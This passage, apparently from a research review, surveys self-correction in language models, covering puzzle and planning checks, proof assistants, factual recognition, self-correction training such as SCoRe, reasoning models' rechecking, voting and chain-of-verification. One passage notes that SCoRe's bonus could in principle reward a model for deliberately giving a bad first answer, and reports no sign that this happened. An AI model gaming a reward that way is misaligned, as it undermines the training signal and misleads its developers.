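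For up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 either judged its own solutions or received verdicts from a program that checks them correctly. In another condition, it kept trying, without seeing its earlier attempts, until the program accepted a solution. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program gives verdict | Program names first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts, program checks | Commonest of 15 answers |
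|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Every score rose when a program checked these answers, even though none of them is a program. Majority voting achieved almost nothing because correct answers were rare.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the details of the feedback matter little, because fresh attempts did about as well as revised ones. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while fresh attempts reached 68%.

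In a separate test as a checker, GPT-4 rejected 95.8% of correct colourings and 97.1% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. At those rates, it would discard nearly all its right answers in the self-checking loop and continue until time ran out. Its critiques of colourings also mentioned connections that did not exist and gave points the wrong colours. On ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected only 15.5% of correct plans. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logical structure as the ordinary version, so GPT-4 must be worse at following the check when the names are unfamiliar.

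In Game of 24, even a fairly accurate checker may achieve little. GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of wrong expressions and rejected 20.7% of right ones. At those rates, with only five right answers among 100 first attempts, it would accept about four right expressions and ten wrong ones, so most of the answers that ended the loop would be wrong. Sometimes GPT-4 calculated that an expression equalled 24 and then marked it incorrect.

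Kamoi and colleagues were too optimistic about GPT-4 when they listed Game of 24 among the tasks where self-correction should work. They reasoned that anyone can see whether an expression makes 24, which is fair for a person with a calculator.

### What changed between the failures and the successes?

The GPT-4 experiments and those of Stav and colleagues used different models, tasks and prompts. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the effects of these differences because it returns to Blocksworld. Its main model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote a plan, reviewed it and tried again with its earlier plans and critiques in its context, until it approved a plan or reached ten rounds.

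For every move, the review request required the model to state the conditions for the move, check whether they held, and write down where all the blocks stood afterwards. In one example, the plan picks up a block at step nine, but the record shows that another block has been on top of it since step six. The critic can reject the plan because of that conflict alone, without forming an overall impression of it.

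This raised accuracy on puzzles with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 85.5%. A majority vote over five critiques raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% that Gemini reached with a correct checking program. On the misleadingly named version, voting raised the score from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as with the program, so Gemini's planning limited its score there more than its checking did.

Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the review request to find out which instructions mattered, and tested each version on 1,000 puzzles with up to seven blocks.

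| Review request | First plan correct | Final plan correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the puzzle and the procedure for each move | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Procedure without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| "Verify each action", without the procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Verify the plan by reasoning step by step | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The model and puzzles stayed the same, so most of the improvement came from changing the request. A general instruction to verify the plan achieved almost nothing, which helps explain why so many experiments with instructions like "review your answer" found no gain.

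The way a prompt presents a problem can determine whether the model can check its answer. Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini with prompt templates from the study by Stechly and colleagues. With the plainest template and the puzzles in ordinary English, self-critique raised accuracy from 18.5% to 19.2%. With the puzzles in a formal planning notation and an instruction to reason step by step, it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 65.0%. The first gain was smaller than the 15 points GPT-4 gained in the 2024 study, so Gemini did not always benefit more from self-critique.

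How much the method helps also depends on the model. With the full method, GPT-4o gained 21 points on the smaller puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 22, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model, did not improve. The procedure seems to work only for models that can keep track of the blocks while following it.

Some of these gains may come from restricting the first attempt. The planning request told the model to provide only the plan, so the review was its first chance to write down where the blocks stood. The strongest sign of this is that revision raised Gemini's accuracy from 3.8% to 100% on a smaller set called Movie, where earlier researchers had already reached 100% by having a model reason before it answered. The main experiment also used about six requests per puzzle, and Bohnet and colleagues did not test whether six fresh plans, checked in the same way, would have done as well.

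So the early failures showed that a task's theoretical ease of checking is a poor guide to what a given model will do, but not that models can't check plans. The cause of the failure on graph colouring is less clear, because neither Stav and colleagues nor Bohnet and colleagues repeated that test. Checking a colouring and checking a SAT solution both mean going through a list of simple conditions, so newer models might well do better if told to check the connections one at a time.

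### Giving reasoning an outside checker

When a model is bad at checking its own answers, a tool can do part of the checking. In 2023, Gou and colleagues introduced an early example, *CRITIC*, which let a model use tools such as a code interpreter when criticising its answers, including its solutions to arithmetic problems. According to Stechly and colleagues, Gou's team was the first to notice that self-critique could do worse than critique based on a sound check. Other researchers have connected models to programs that test logical arguments.

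A tool checks only the part of the reasoning that the model gives it. In the yogurt problem, GPT-3.5 multiplied the daily cost by the number of packs instead of the number of days. A calculator would have confirmed that 15 × $2.50 is $37.50, but it could not have detected that the model had set up the wrong calculation.

A proof assistant checks much more than a software test, which covers only the inputs it tries. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and the proof assistant checks whether every step follows from the rules. If a step doesn't, the model can use the error message to try again. Baldur, a 2023 system that Kamoi and colleagues describe, used this feedback with a model trained to repair proofs. An accepted proof covers every case in its statement, but the proof assistant can't check whether the statement expresses what the user wanted. Test suites have a similar limit,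 since passing one doesn't show that it tests the right behaviour.

Proofs about programs involve both code and reasoning. Suppose a model proves that a program can't crash with a memory error while it runs as a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. The proof is about code, but the model has to construct an argument, and the proof assistant can check that argument without running the program. The proof establishes only that property, so the program could still produce wrong results or have faults that appear only when several threads run together.

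Most mathematical arguments are informal proofs, written in ordinary language with some steps left out. The checker has to decide whether each missing step is obvious, difficult or false, which can take as much skill as writing the proof. GPT-5 detected most of the faulty olympiad solutions in the experiment by Pandit and colleagues, but it was less good at finding the first error. A model can therefore give useful criticism of an informal proof, but it can't guarantee correctness as a proof assistant can. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* tries to improve this ability directly by using reinforcement learning to train a model both to answer and to verify.

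In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues rank checks from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided judgment at the bottom. They observe that systems with higher-ranked checks improve more reliably. This is a judgment about a varied literature, not the result of a controlled comparison, but the puzzle experiments fit it well. The same model solved far more problems when a correct program checked its answers than when it checked them itself.

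### Facts with nothing to recompute

Suppose a model answers from memory that a little-known inventor patented a lamp in 1883, when the right year is 1881. The model has no calculation to repeat or conditions to test. It might rule out 1650 because that conflicts with other information it has learned, but 1881 and 1883 are both plausible. If it recalls 1883 again on a second pass, the agreement is weak evidence that the year is right, because both answers came from the same memory.

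Recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish this factual gap from the computational gap found in puzzles. They trained eight open-weight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could generally tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right answers. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they stopped being able to recall the invented facts sooner than they stopped being able to recognise them.

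A similar gap appeared in leading models with real facts. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. It could therefore recognise many scores it could not recall. The gap was smaller for facts the web covers heavily, which the models could usually both recall and recognise, and for the least-covered facts, where they could often do neither. Longer reasoning did not close the gap.

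This finding qualifies the near-zero result of Song and colleagues but does not contradict it. Natural Questions mixes well-known and obscure facts, so an average could hide a gap on some of them. Song and colleagues also had each model judge its own errors, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers. A model's own errors are likely to be the ones it finds most plausible.

Results from music charts support this explanation. When asked whether a song had held a particular chart position in a given week, the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held it a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. In the training experiments, models that had learned an updated fact often still confirmed the old version. A model that relies on an answer seeming familiar can therefore accept one that is nearly right or used to be true.

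Davidson and colleagues did not ask the models to revise their own answers, so the experiment does not show that self-review works on facts. Recognizing a wrong answer also does not supply the right one. A model that correctly rejects 1883 may still fail to produce the correct year.

### Six kinds of task

Whether an answer can be checked explains the evidence better than whether it is code or reasoning, as long as we also consider who has to do the checking. The table compares six kinds of task on that basis.

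| Task | What can be checked | Who or what can check it | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with listed conditions | Whether the solution meets each condition | The model, if it can test them one by one; a simple program | Five recent models removed about 66% of their SAT errors on average and spoiled few right answers, but GPT-4 failed at checking graph colourings |
| Plans with stated rules | Whether each move is allowed and the plan reaches its goal | A capable model with a detailed procedure; a planning program | Large gains for some models with a move-by-move check, but almost none from a general request to verify |
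| Programs with supplied tests | The output on the inputs tested | The computer | Repair usually improves first programs, though not always more than fresh attempts, and untested faults can remain |
| Formal proofs | Every step from the assumptions to the conclusion | A proof assistant | An accepted proof establishes its formal statement, but someone must judge whether that is the right statement |
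| Word problems and informal proofs | Calculations and individual steps, but less easily the reading of the problem or missing steps | The model, imperfectly; a tool for the calculations | Unaided revision gives unreliable gains, although strong models can detect many errors |
| Facts recalled from memory | Whether the answer seems familiar and fits other known facts | The model's own memory; a search or document, if available | Filtering its own answers hardly helped Qwen2; GPT-5.4 recognised some facts it could not recall, but did not have to revise its own answers |

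## Can training teach a model to correct itself?

Most of the experiments so far changed the request but not the model. Training could instead change the model so that it routinely checks and repairs its answers. The simplest way is fine-tuning, which means collecting examples in which a right answer follows a wrong one and adjusting the model to make such text more probable.

### Why examples of corrections are not enough

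In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash before proposing an alternative. The model answered competition problems from MATH twice and was asked in between to correct any error. One method, STaR, trained the model only on its successful corrections. Another, Pair-SFT, trained it on wrong answers matched with right answers to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to show the model that it could leave an answer unchanged.

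The table gives percentages of all 500 test problems. The last row is SCoRe, the method they went on to develop.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
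| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

After training on successful corrections alone, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than before, probably because the first answer in every example was wrong. Adding examples in which both answers were right removed most of the damage, but the Pair-SFT model then corrected nothing. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give a good first answer and then leave it unchanged.

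Fine-tuning also suffers from distribution shift, meaning that the mistakes in the training examples differ from those the model makes later. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. The same happened with code. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when the trained model revised its own programs for HumanEval, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

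Fine-tuning sometimes works. Yang and colleagues gained almost 12 points on yes-or-no questions by training on a mixture of right and wrong first answers. But these questions have only two possible answers, so a model that recognises its first answer is wrong also knows the right one.

### Two attempts and a reward for improving

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning. The model generates new first attempts throughout training, so it trains on its current mistakes, and a program rewards answers that match the answer key. This addresses distribution shift but not collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only correct second answers, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow. A model can earn that reward by solving the problem on the first attempt and repeating its answer.

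They therefore split the training into two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. It can't raise its score by answering better at the start, so it has to make the second attempt better than the first. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

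Here α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. Suppose α is 2, and each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Two right answers then score 2 in total, and two wrong ones score 0. Correcting a wrong answer scores 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, while changing a right answer to a wrong one scores 1 + 0 − 2 = −1.

With these numbers, a model receives a higher reward for correcting a mistake than for making none, so it could in principle gain from a bad first answer. There is no sign that this happened on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

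The trained model gained 4.4 points from its second attempt, with 29 recoveries and 7 harmful flips. The paper's headline figure of 15.6 points is larger because it compares this gain with the original model's loss of 11.2. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 come from fewer harmful flips and only 1.2 from more recoveries. The original model's loss also depended on the prompt, which began "There might be an error in the solution above". With Self-Refine's prompts, it lost only one point.

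On code, more of the gain came from actual repair. After training on MBPP, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 52.4% on HumanEval with its first programs and 64.6% with its second, even though the code was not run between attempts. The share of all problems it got wrong at first and then right rose from 7.9% before training to 15.2% after.

Both stages seem to matter. Without the first, the gain on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6, though these differences amount to only about ten problems. Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with voting, generating 32 answers in total for each method. Majority voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16 answers and revising each once raised it by 10.5. For this model, revising an existing answer helped more than generating another from scratch. They trained the model for only one round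 of revision, so further rounds may help less.

### Later methods

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, trained models to alternate between solving and checking within one response, trying again whenever a check ends in "incorrect". They first fine-tuned each model on 3,100 to 4,600 examples containing its own failed attempts, training it to imitate only the checks and the final correct solution. They then used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems, with rewards based on an answer key.

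Qwen2.5-Math-7B caught more wrong first answers when it examined the answer without solving the problem again. These checks caught 68% of wrong answers and accepted 83% of right ones. When the model checked by solving the problem again, it caught 57% and accepted 91%. Ma and colleagues chose the first kind of check because it was less biased towards accepting answers.

On MATH, fine-tuning raised this model's accuracy from 51.0% to 81.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.4%. Most of that gain probably has little to do with self-correction, since fine-tuning on the same amount of another model's long reasoning reached 80.2%, and Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 83.2%. Llama 3.1 8B improved less, from 48.0% to 49.6% after fine-tuning and 55.0% after reinforcement learning.

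*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites S²R as showing that reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning, makes self-correction usable. The accuracy figures are consistent with this claim for Llama but not for Qwen. The Qwen model's revisions are better evidence for it, because reinforcement learning made the model correct more of its wrong answers and change fewer right ones to wrong.

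Newer projects still have to work around collapse. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that when only the final answer earns a reward, wrong-to-right revisions are too rare to learn from, and the model learns to keep its first answer. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, first optimises only the second attempt and then both, much like SCoRe. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first improves the model's individual steps, then trains it to flag and replace wrong steps within the solution.

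### How reasoning models come to write "Wait"

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned to recheck their work without a special reward for it. During training, the model writes several long responses to the same problem, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches a key. Training then makes the rewarded responses more probable. Suppose the model makes the same mistake in all eight attempts, but in two of them it writes "Wait", recalculates and reaches the right answer. The whole text of those two becomes more probable, including the "Wait" and the new calculation. Over many problems, useful rechecking can become more frequent without anyone labelling corrections.

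The external check therefore happens during training, where the answer key serves the same purpose as supplied tests in code repair. In use, the model relies on the habits reinforced in training, and nothing outside it confirms any particular answer. This kind of training also needs questions whose answers a program can score.

Training appears to make reasoning models question steps that don't look wrong. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates corrections that follow a visible contradiction or failed check from those that start from doubt alone. Corrections that started from doubt alone were largely absent in ordinary models but appeared consistently in reasoning models. The count covers only responses that ended with the right answer, so it doesn't show how often doubt led a model to a wrong one.

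Reinforcement learning does not always increase rechecking. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million responses that small Qwen and Llama models wrote at different points in this training. Only 6.3% contained a change of approach signalled by words such as "wait", and these changes did not become more common as training went on.

Changes of approach were also associated with lower accuracy. For the smallest model, 2.6% of responses with a change were right, compared with 16.4% of the others. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because about five-sixths of the changes came on sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. The changes may not have caused the errors, since a model may be more likely to change its approach when its solution is already going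 badly. The training was also modest, raising this model's accuracy on mathematics only from 31% to 35%, so the study provides little evidence about what happens at the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

### Was the ability already there?

Training may mostly bring out an ability that the model already has. Tsui found that models often miss errors in their own responses that they would correct in a user's message. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after each error, average success rose from 18.3% to 79.6% on the GSM8K problems and from 20.0% to 50.4% on the competition problems, with no further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

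Tsui then compared six ordinary models, prompted with "Wait", to their reasoning counterparts. Most pairs scored about the same, which suggests that reinforcement learning had added little beyond the habit. But four of the pairs each consist of one Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off and on, so the ordinary version had already been through the training. According to Tie and colleagues, DeepSeek trained the fifth ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3, on R1's patterns of verification and reflection. That leaves Microsoft's phi-4, which scored 70.4% with "Wait", while its reasoning version scored 70.7%.

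This test also added "Wait" only after wrong answers, so it didn't measure how often a model would change a right answer to a wrong one. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured changes in both directions by giving their smallest model a prompt that began with "Wait" and asked it to reconsider its answer. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Their counts imply that it corrected 23.3% of its wrong answers and spoiled 22.8% of its right ones. At those rates, the prompt would lower the accuracy of any model that started much above 50%. On crossword clues, the gain was less than half a percentage point.

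In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors without adding any hint. Each model wrote the opening of a solution, and another model altered it, for example by changing an overtime rate from 1.2 times normal pay to 1.5. The first model then finished the solution. In another condition, it continued an altered opening written by a different model. The table shows the percentage of right answers on GSM8K.

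| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |

The first two are reasoning models. Silver and colleagues conclude that reasoning training amplified an existing ability. The results for the ordinary models support this, since the two large ones recovered in about 40% of cases, though the three smaller ones rarely did. QwQ's drop to 24.0% suggests that its skill depended on continuing text in its own style. Some of the planted errors contradicted the question, so a model could find them by rereading it. The researchers also could not confirm that every company hosting the models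 made them continue the altered text as intended.

A right answer after a planted error doesn't necessarily mean the model corrected the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that R1 models gave the right final answer but left the error uncorrected in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6%.

Recovery rates also depend on how the experimenter plants the error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in solutions that Gemma 2 9B had got right. On GSM8K, the model then gave a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, while the larger Gemma in Silver and colleagues' test failed in almost 88% of cases. Jia and Mu's use of only solved problems can't explain much of that gap, because the larger model solved 91% of its test problems unaided. Changing a single number or operator may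 leave the correct figures elsewhere in the text, where the model can still use them.

If training amplifies an existing ability, it should achieve little where that ability is missing. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found this with models that reasoned poorly in Korean. Reinforcement learning did not teach them to correct wrong solutions in that language.

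### How often rechecking changes the answer

When reasoning models check their answers, they rarely correct a wrong one. *First Try Matters* examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and marked every point where a model stated a possible answer. More than 90% of the reflections after the first stated answer left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first stated answer made up between 17% and 48% of the output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones.

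Reinforcement learning mainly improved the first answer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the gain from later reflection by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Fine-tuning on reflective text had much the same effect. Models trained on responses containing six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on responses containing one, and nearly all of the difference came from better first answers. Models trained only on responses that contained a real correction were no better at correcting themselves than models trained on responses that contained none.

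But this method misses corrections a model makes before it states an answer. If the model catches and fixes a slip halfway through a calculation, the method counts its first answer as correct. The results are therefore compatible with reasoning models recovering from planted errors, and with training that makes checks before the first answer more effective.

Later reflection can still help. When software stopped Qwen3-8B at its first stated answer, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The reflections it cut off would have removed about a fifth of the errors, but taken up roughly 30% of the text. *AhaPro* (2026) illustrates two ways rechecking can fail. The reasoning may not improve, or the model may not keep the improvement.

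Asking a reasoning model to review its finished answer may add little more. In CorrectBench, a comparison of correction methods, Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain only marginally and take much longer. That conclusion rests largely on DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model and Tsui does not. QwQ-32B, a clearer example of a reasoning model, improved considerably on most question sets. But its first scores were oddly low, including 19.9% on HumanEval, so the extra rounds may have repaired badly formatted answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored below the much older GPT-3.5 on MATH, which also suggests that the scores measured more than reasoning. These problems and the small question sets make the benchmark weak evidence about how much room for improvement is left.

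### Beyond mathematics with an answer key

Ma and colleagues tested whether a model trained to check mathematics also improves at other tasks. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly before their training and after each stage, along with the percentage for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

| Task | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Alibaba's version |
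|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (FOLIO) | 37.9 | 58.1 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Reasoning about code (CRUXEval) | 40.8 | 48.0 | 50.9 | 28.0 |
| Questions combining several facts (StrategyQA) | 61.1 | 88.7 | 90.8 | 81.2 |
| Science and technology (MMLU-Pro) | 46.0 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 44.7 |

Ma and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that checking is a general skill. But the scores don't measure how many answers the model corrected. The original model was also poor at following instructions, so almost any training might have raised some of its scores. Reinforcement learning, the stage meant to improve the checking, added at most 3.5 points on any task.

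Results for models trained on R1's output are mixed. In Zhang's tests, a 7-billion-parameter version improved from 66.6% to 77.8% on causal reasoning after reviewing its answers, while an 8-billion-parameter version fell from 85.4% to 83.6% on BoolQ. Zhang did not test whether R1's training caused either result. On open-ended work, *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures when models reflect on their answers.

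There is even less evidence on the strongest current models, partly because many companies don't let outsiders write the start of a model's reply, which planted-error tests require. Earlier results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro show that strong reasoning models don't reliably gain much from a separate review, but those results don't measure how well the models correct themselves while reasoning.

For factual questions, the closest evidence comes from Jia and Mu, who inserted false statements into Gemma's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly. How often it then gave a wrong answer depended heavily on the subject, from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a set of general facts about the world. A small model trained on R1's output followed planted errors less often across mathematics, knowledge and other reasoning, which suggests that some resistance carries over. However,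 it came from a different model family, so its training may not be the only cause. The test also used only questions the models had already answered correctly, so it doesn't show whether they can correct a fact they have remembered wrongly.

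## What helps on closed-book questions when there is no answer key?

When a model wrongly recalls that an inventor patented a lamp in 1883, it has nothing to run or recalculate, and if it checks its answer, it mostly relies on the same memory. Several methods can still remove some of its errors, and each addresses a different cause.

### Voting removes random errors

Majority voting helps when a model's errors are partly random. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and answers it three times independently. All three answers are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

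Suppose instead that the question touches on a common misconception, and the model has only a 30% chance of getting it right. The same sum gives 2.7% + 18.9% = 21.6%, so voting makes the model less accurate. More votes enlarge both effects. With 25 votes, the majority would be right about 98% of the time on the first question and 2% on the second.

A model that scores 70% on a 100-question test may not have a 70% chance of getting each question right. If it always gets the same 70 right and repeats the same wrong answers to the other 30, every vote among its answers is unanimous and the score stays at 70%.

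Voting works better when a question has many possible answers, because the wrong votes may split among them. A right answer with 40% of the votes beats six wrong ones with 10% each. This probably helped Wang and colleagues gain so much from voting on arithmetic problems. Voting works less well when a misconception gathers the wrong votes on one answer.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting on questions whose answers the models could not easily check. They drew 25 answers per question from each of five open-weight models. The BoolQ questions came without their usual passages, so the models had to rely on memory. The other set in the table contains yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

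| Model | BoolQ, single answer | BoolQ, vote of 25 | Exam, single answer | Exam, vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 27.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0 | 79.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1 | 80.0 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 | 77.0 | 28.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 21.4 | 20.2 |

GPT-OSS-20B was the only model that gained much from voting on BoolQ. Its most common answer changed on 9% of the BoolQ questions when the researchers raised the temperature, compared with an average of 2.9% across all models and tasks. Voting seems to have helped the model whose answers varied most, as expected from the arithmetic. But the test used only 100 BoolQ questions, so even this gain is uncertain.

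Every model did worse than guessing on the exam questions, partly because the exam's creators kept questions that leading models had answered wrongly. There were only 35 questions, but they show what voting does when a model tends to choose the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues' gains from voting required no outside check on the answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that voting succeeds in mathematics because an outside check can filter the answers.

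### Votes from different models

A panel of different models should do better than one model voting with itself if the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a multiple-choice question about that country's law, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, though someone without an answer key would not know which model was best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the panel had no way to identify the right answer.

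Using better models does not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Shared facts and misconceptions may not fully explain this agreement. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models a string of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D, some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict.

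Voting among models cannot succeed on a question that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens with 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted only about 2%. Some of these problems may have faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear wrong.

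In a smaller panel of 15 models, the best model scored 92.3% on a mixture of tasks. Picking the panel's best answer to every question would have scored 96.7%. Chen built four programs to choose which model to trust on each question, and the best of them closed less than a tenth of that 4.4-point gap.

Liu (2026) had more success in *LLMs as a Jury*. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 answers to each question, and Liu compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 competition mathematics problems, voting among the 12 scored 36.7%, while a panel of four models that solved each problem independently scored 56.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 points, small enough to be chance. On both sets of questions, having a single model score the answers was less accurate than voting.

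All four panel members gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but on none of the 30 mathematics problems. The 14.3% may be too high, because many answers in Liu's run probably failed for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, such as a length limit or a formatting rule. The panel scored only 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, though one member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85.0% on a sample of the same test in Chen's experiment.

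### Asking about each fact separately

A model can also check the individual facts in its answer, rather than answer the whole question repeatedly as in voting. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a draft, plans questions that would test it, answers them and then rewrites the draft. In one example, the model's draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list.

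This addresses two problems. A model may repeat an error because the error is visible in its draft, just as Gemma kept its visible first answers. It may also make false statements in a long answer that it would reject if asked about them one at a time.

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions of the method to isolate the effect of seeing the draft. They used Llama 65B without search or documents. In one version, the model wrote and answered its questions in a single pass with the draft visible. In the others, it answered them without seeing the draft, either all together or one at a time.

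| Task and measure | No checking | Draft visible | Draft hidden, questions together | Draft hidden, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by job and birthplace, share correct | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Harder lists from Wikipedia categories, share correct | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Questions with several short answers, F1 score | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 |
| Biographies, share of facts supported | 55.9% | 60.8% | – | 63.7% |

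(An F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of all the right answers that it found.)

Every version improved the answers, and the versions that hid the draft improved them more. On the biographies, an extra step that compared each new answer with the draft raised the share of supported facts to 71.4%. With the draft hidden, 22% of items on the harder lists were correct when the model was asked open questions, and 19% when it was asked yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question repeats the claim, and ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether they were right or wrong.

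Much of the improvement came from deleting facts. On the easier lists, the most accurate version of the method cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost a smaller share of their correct facts. Their average length fell from 16.6 facts to 12.3, while the number of supported facts, inferred from the reported percentages, fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. The method is therefore more suitable for someone who wants a reliable biography than for someone who needs a complete list.

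The method has little to break down when a question has one short answer. In Tie and colleagues' average over several newer models, it raised scores by 2.3 points on HotpotQA and lowered them by 1.4 on CommonSenseQA. Each set had only about 100 questions, so neither change is strong evidence that the method helps or hurts.

### A fresh conversation or a second model

Another way to reduce the model's bias toward its own answer is to have it review the work in a new conversation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Claude's F1 score for finding the errors was 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could easily be chance. A new conversation had a clearer advantage over a repeated review in the original one, which scored 21.7%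 in Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026).

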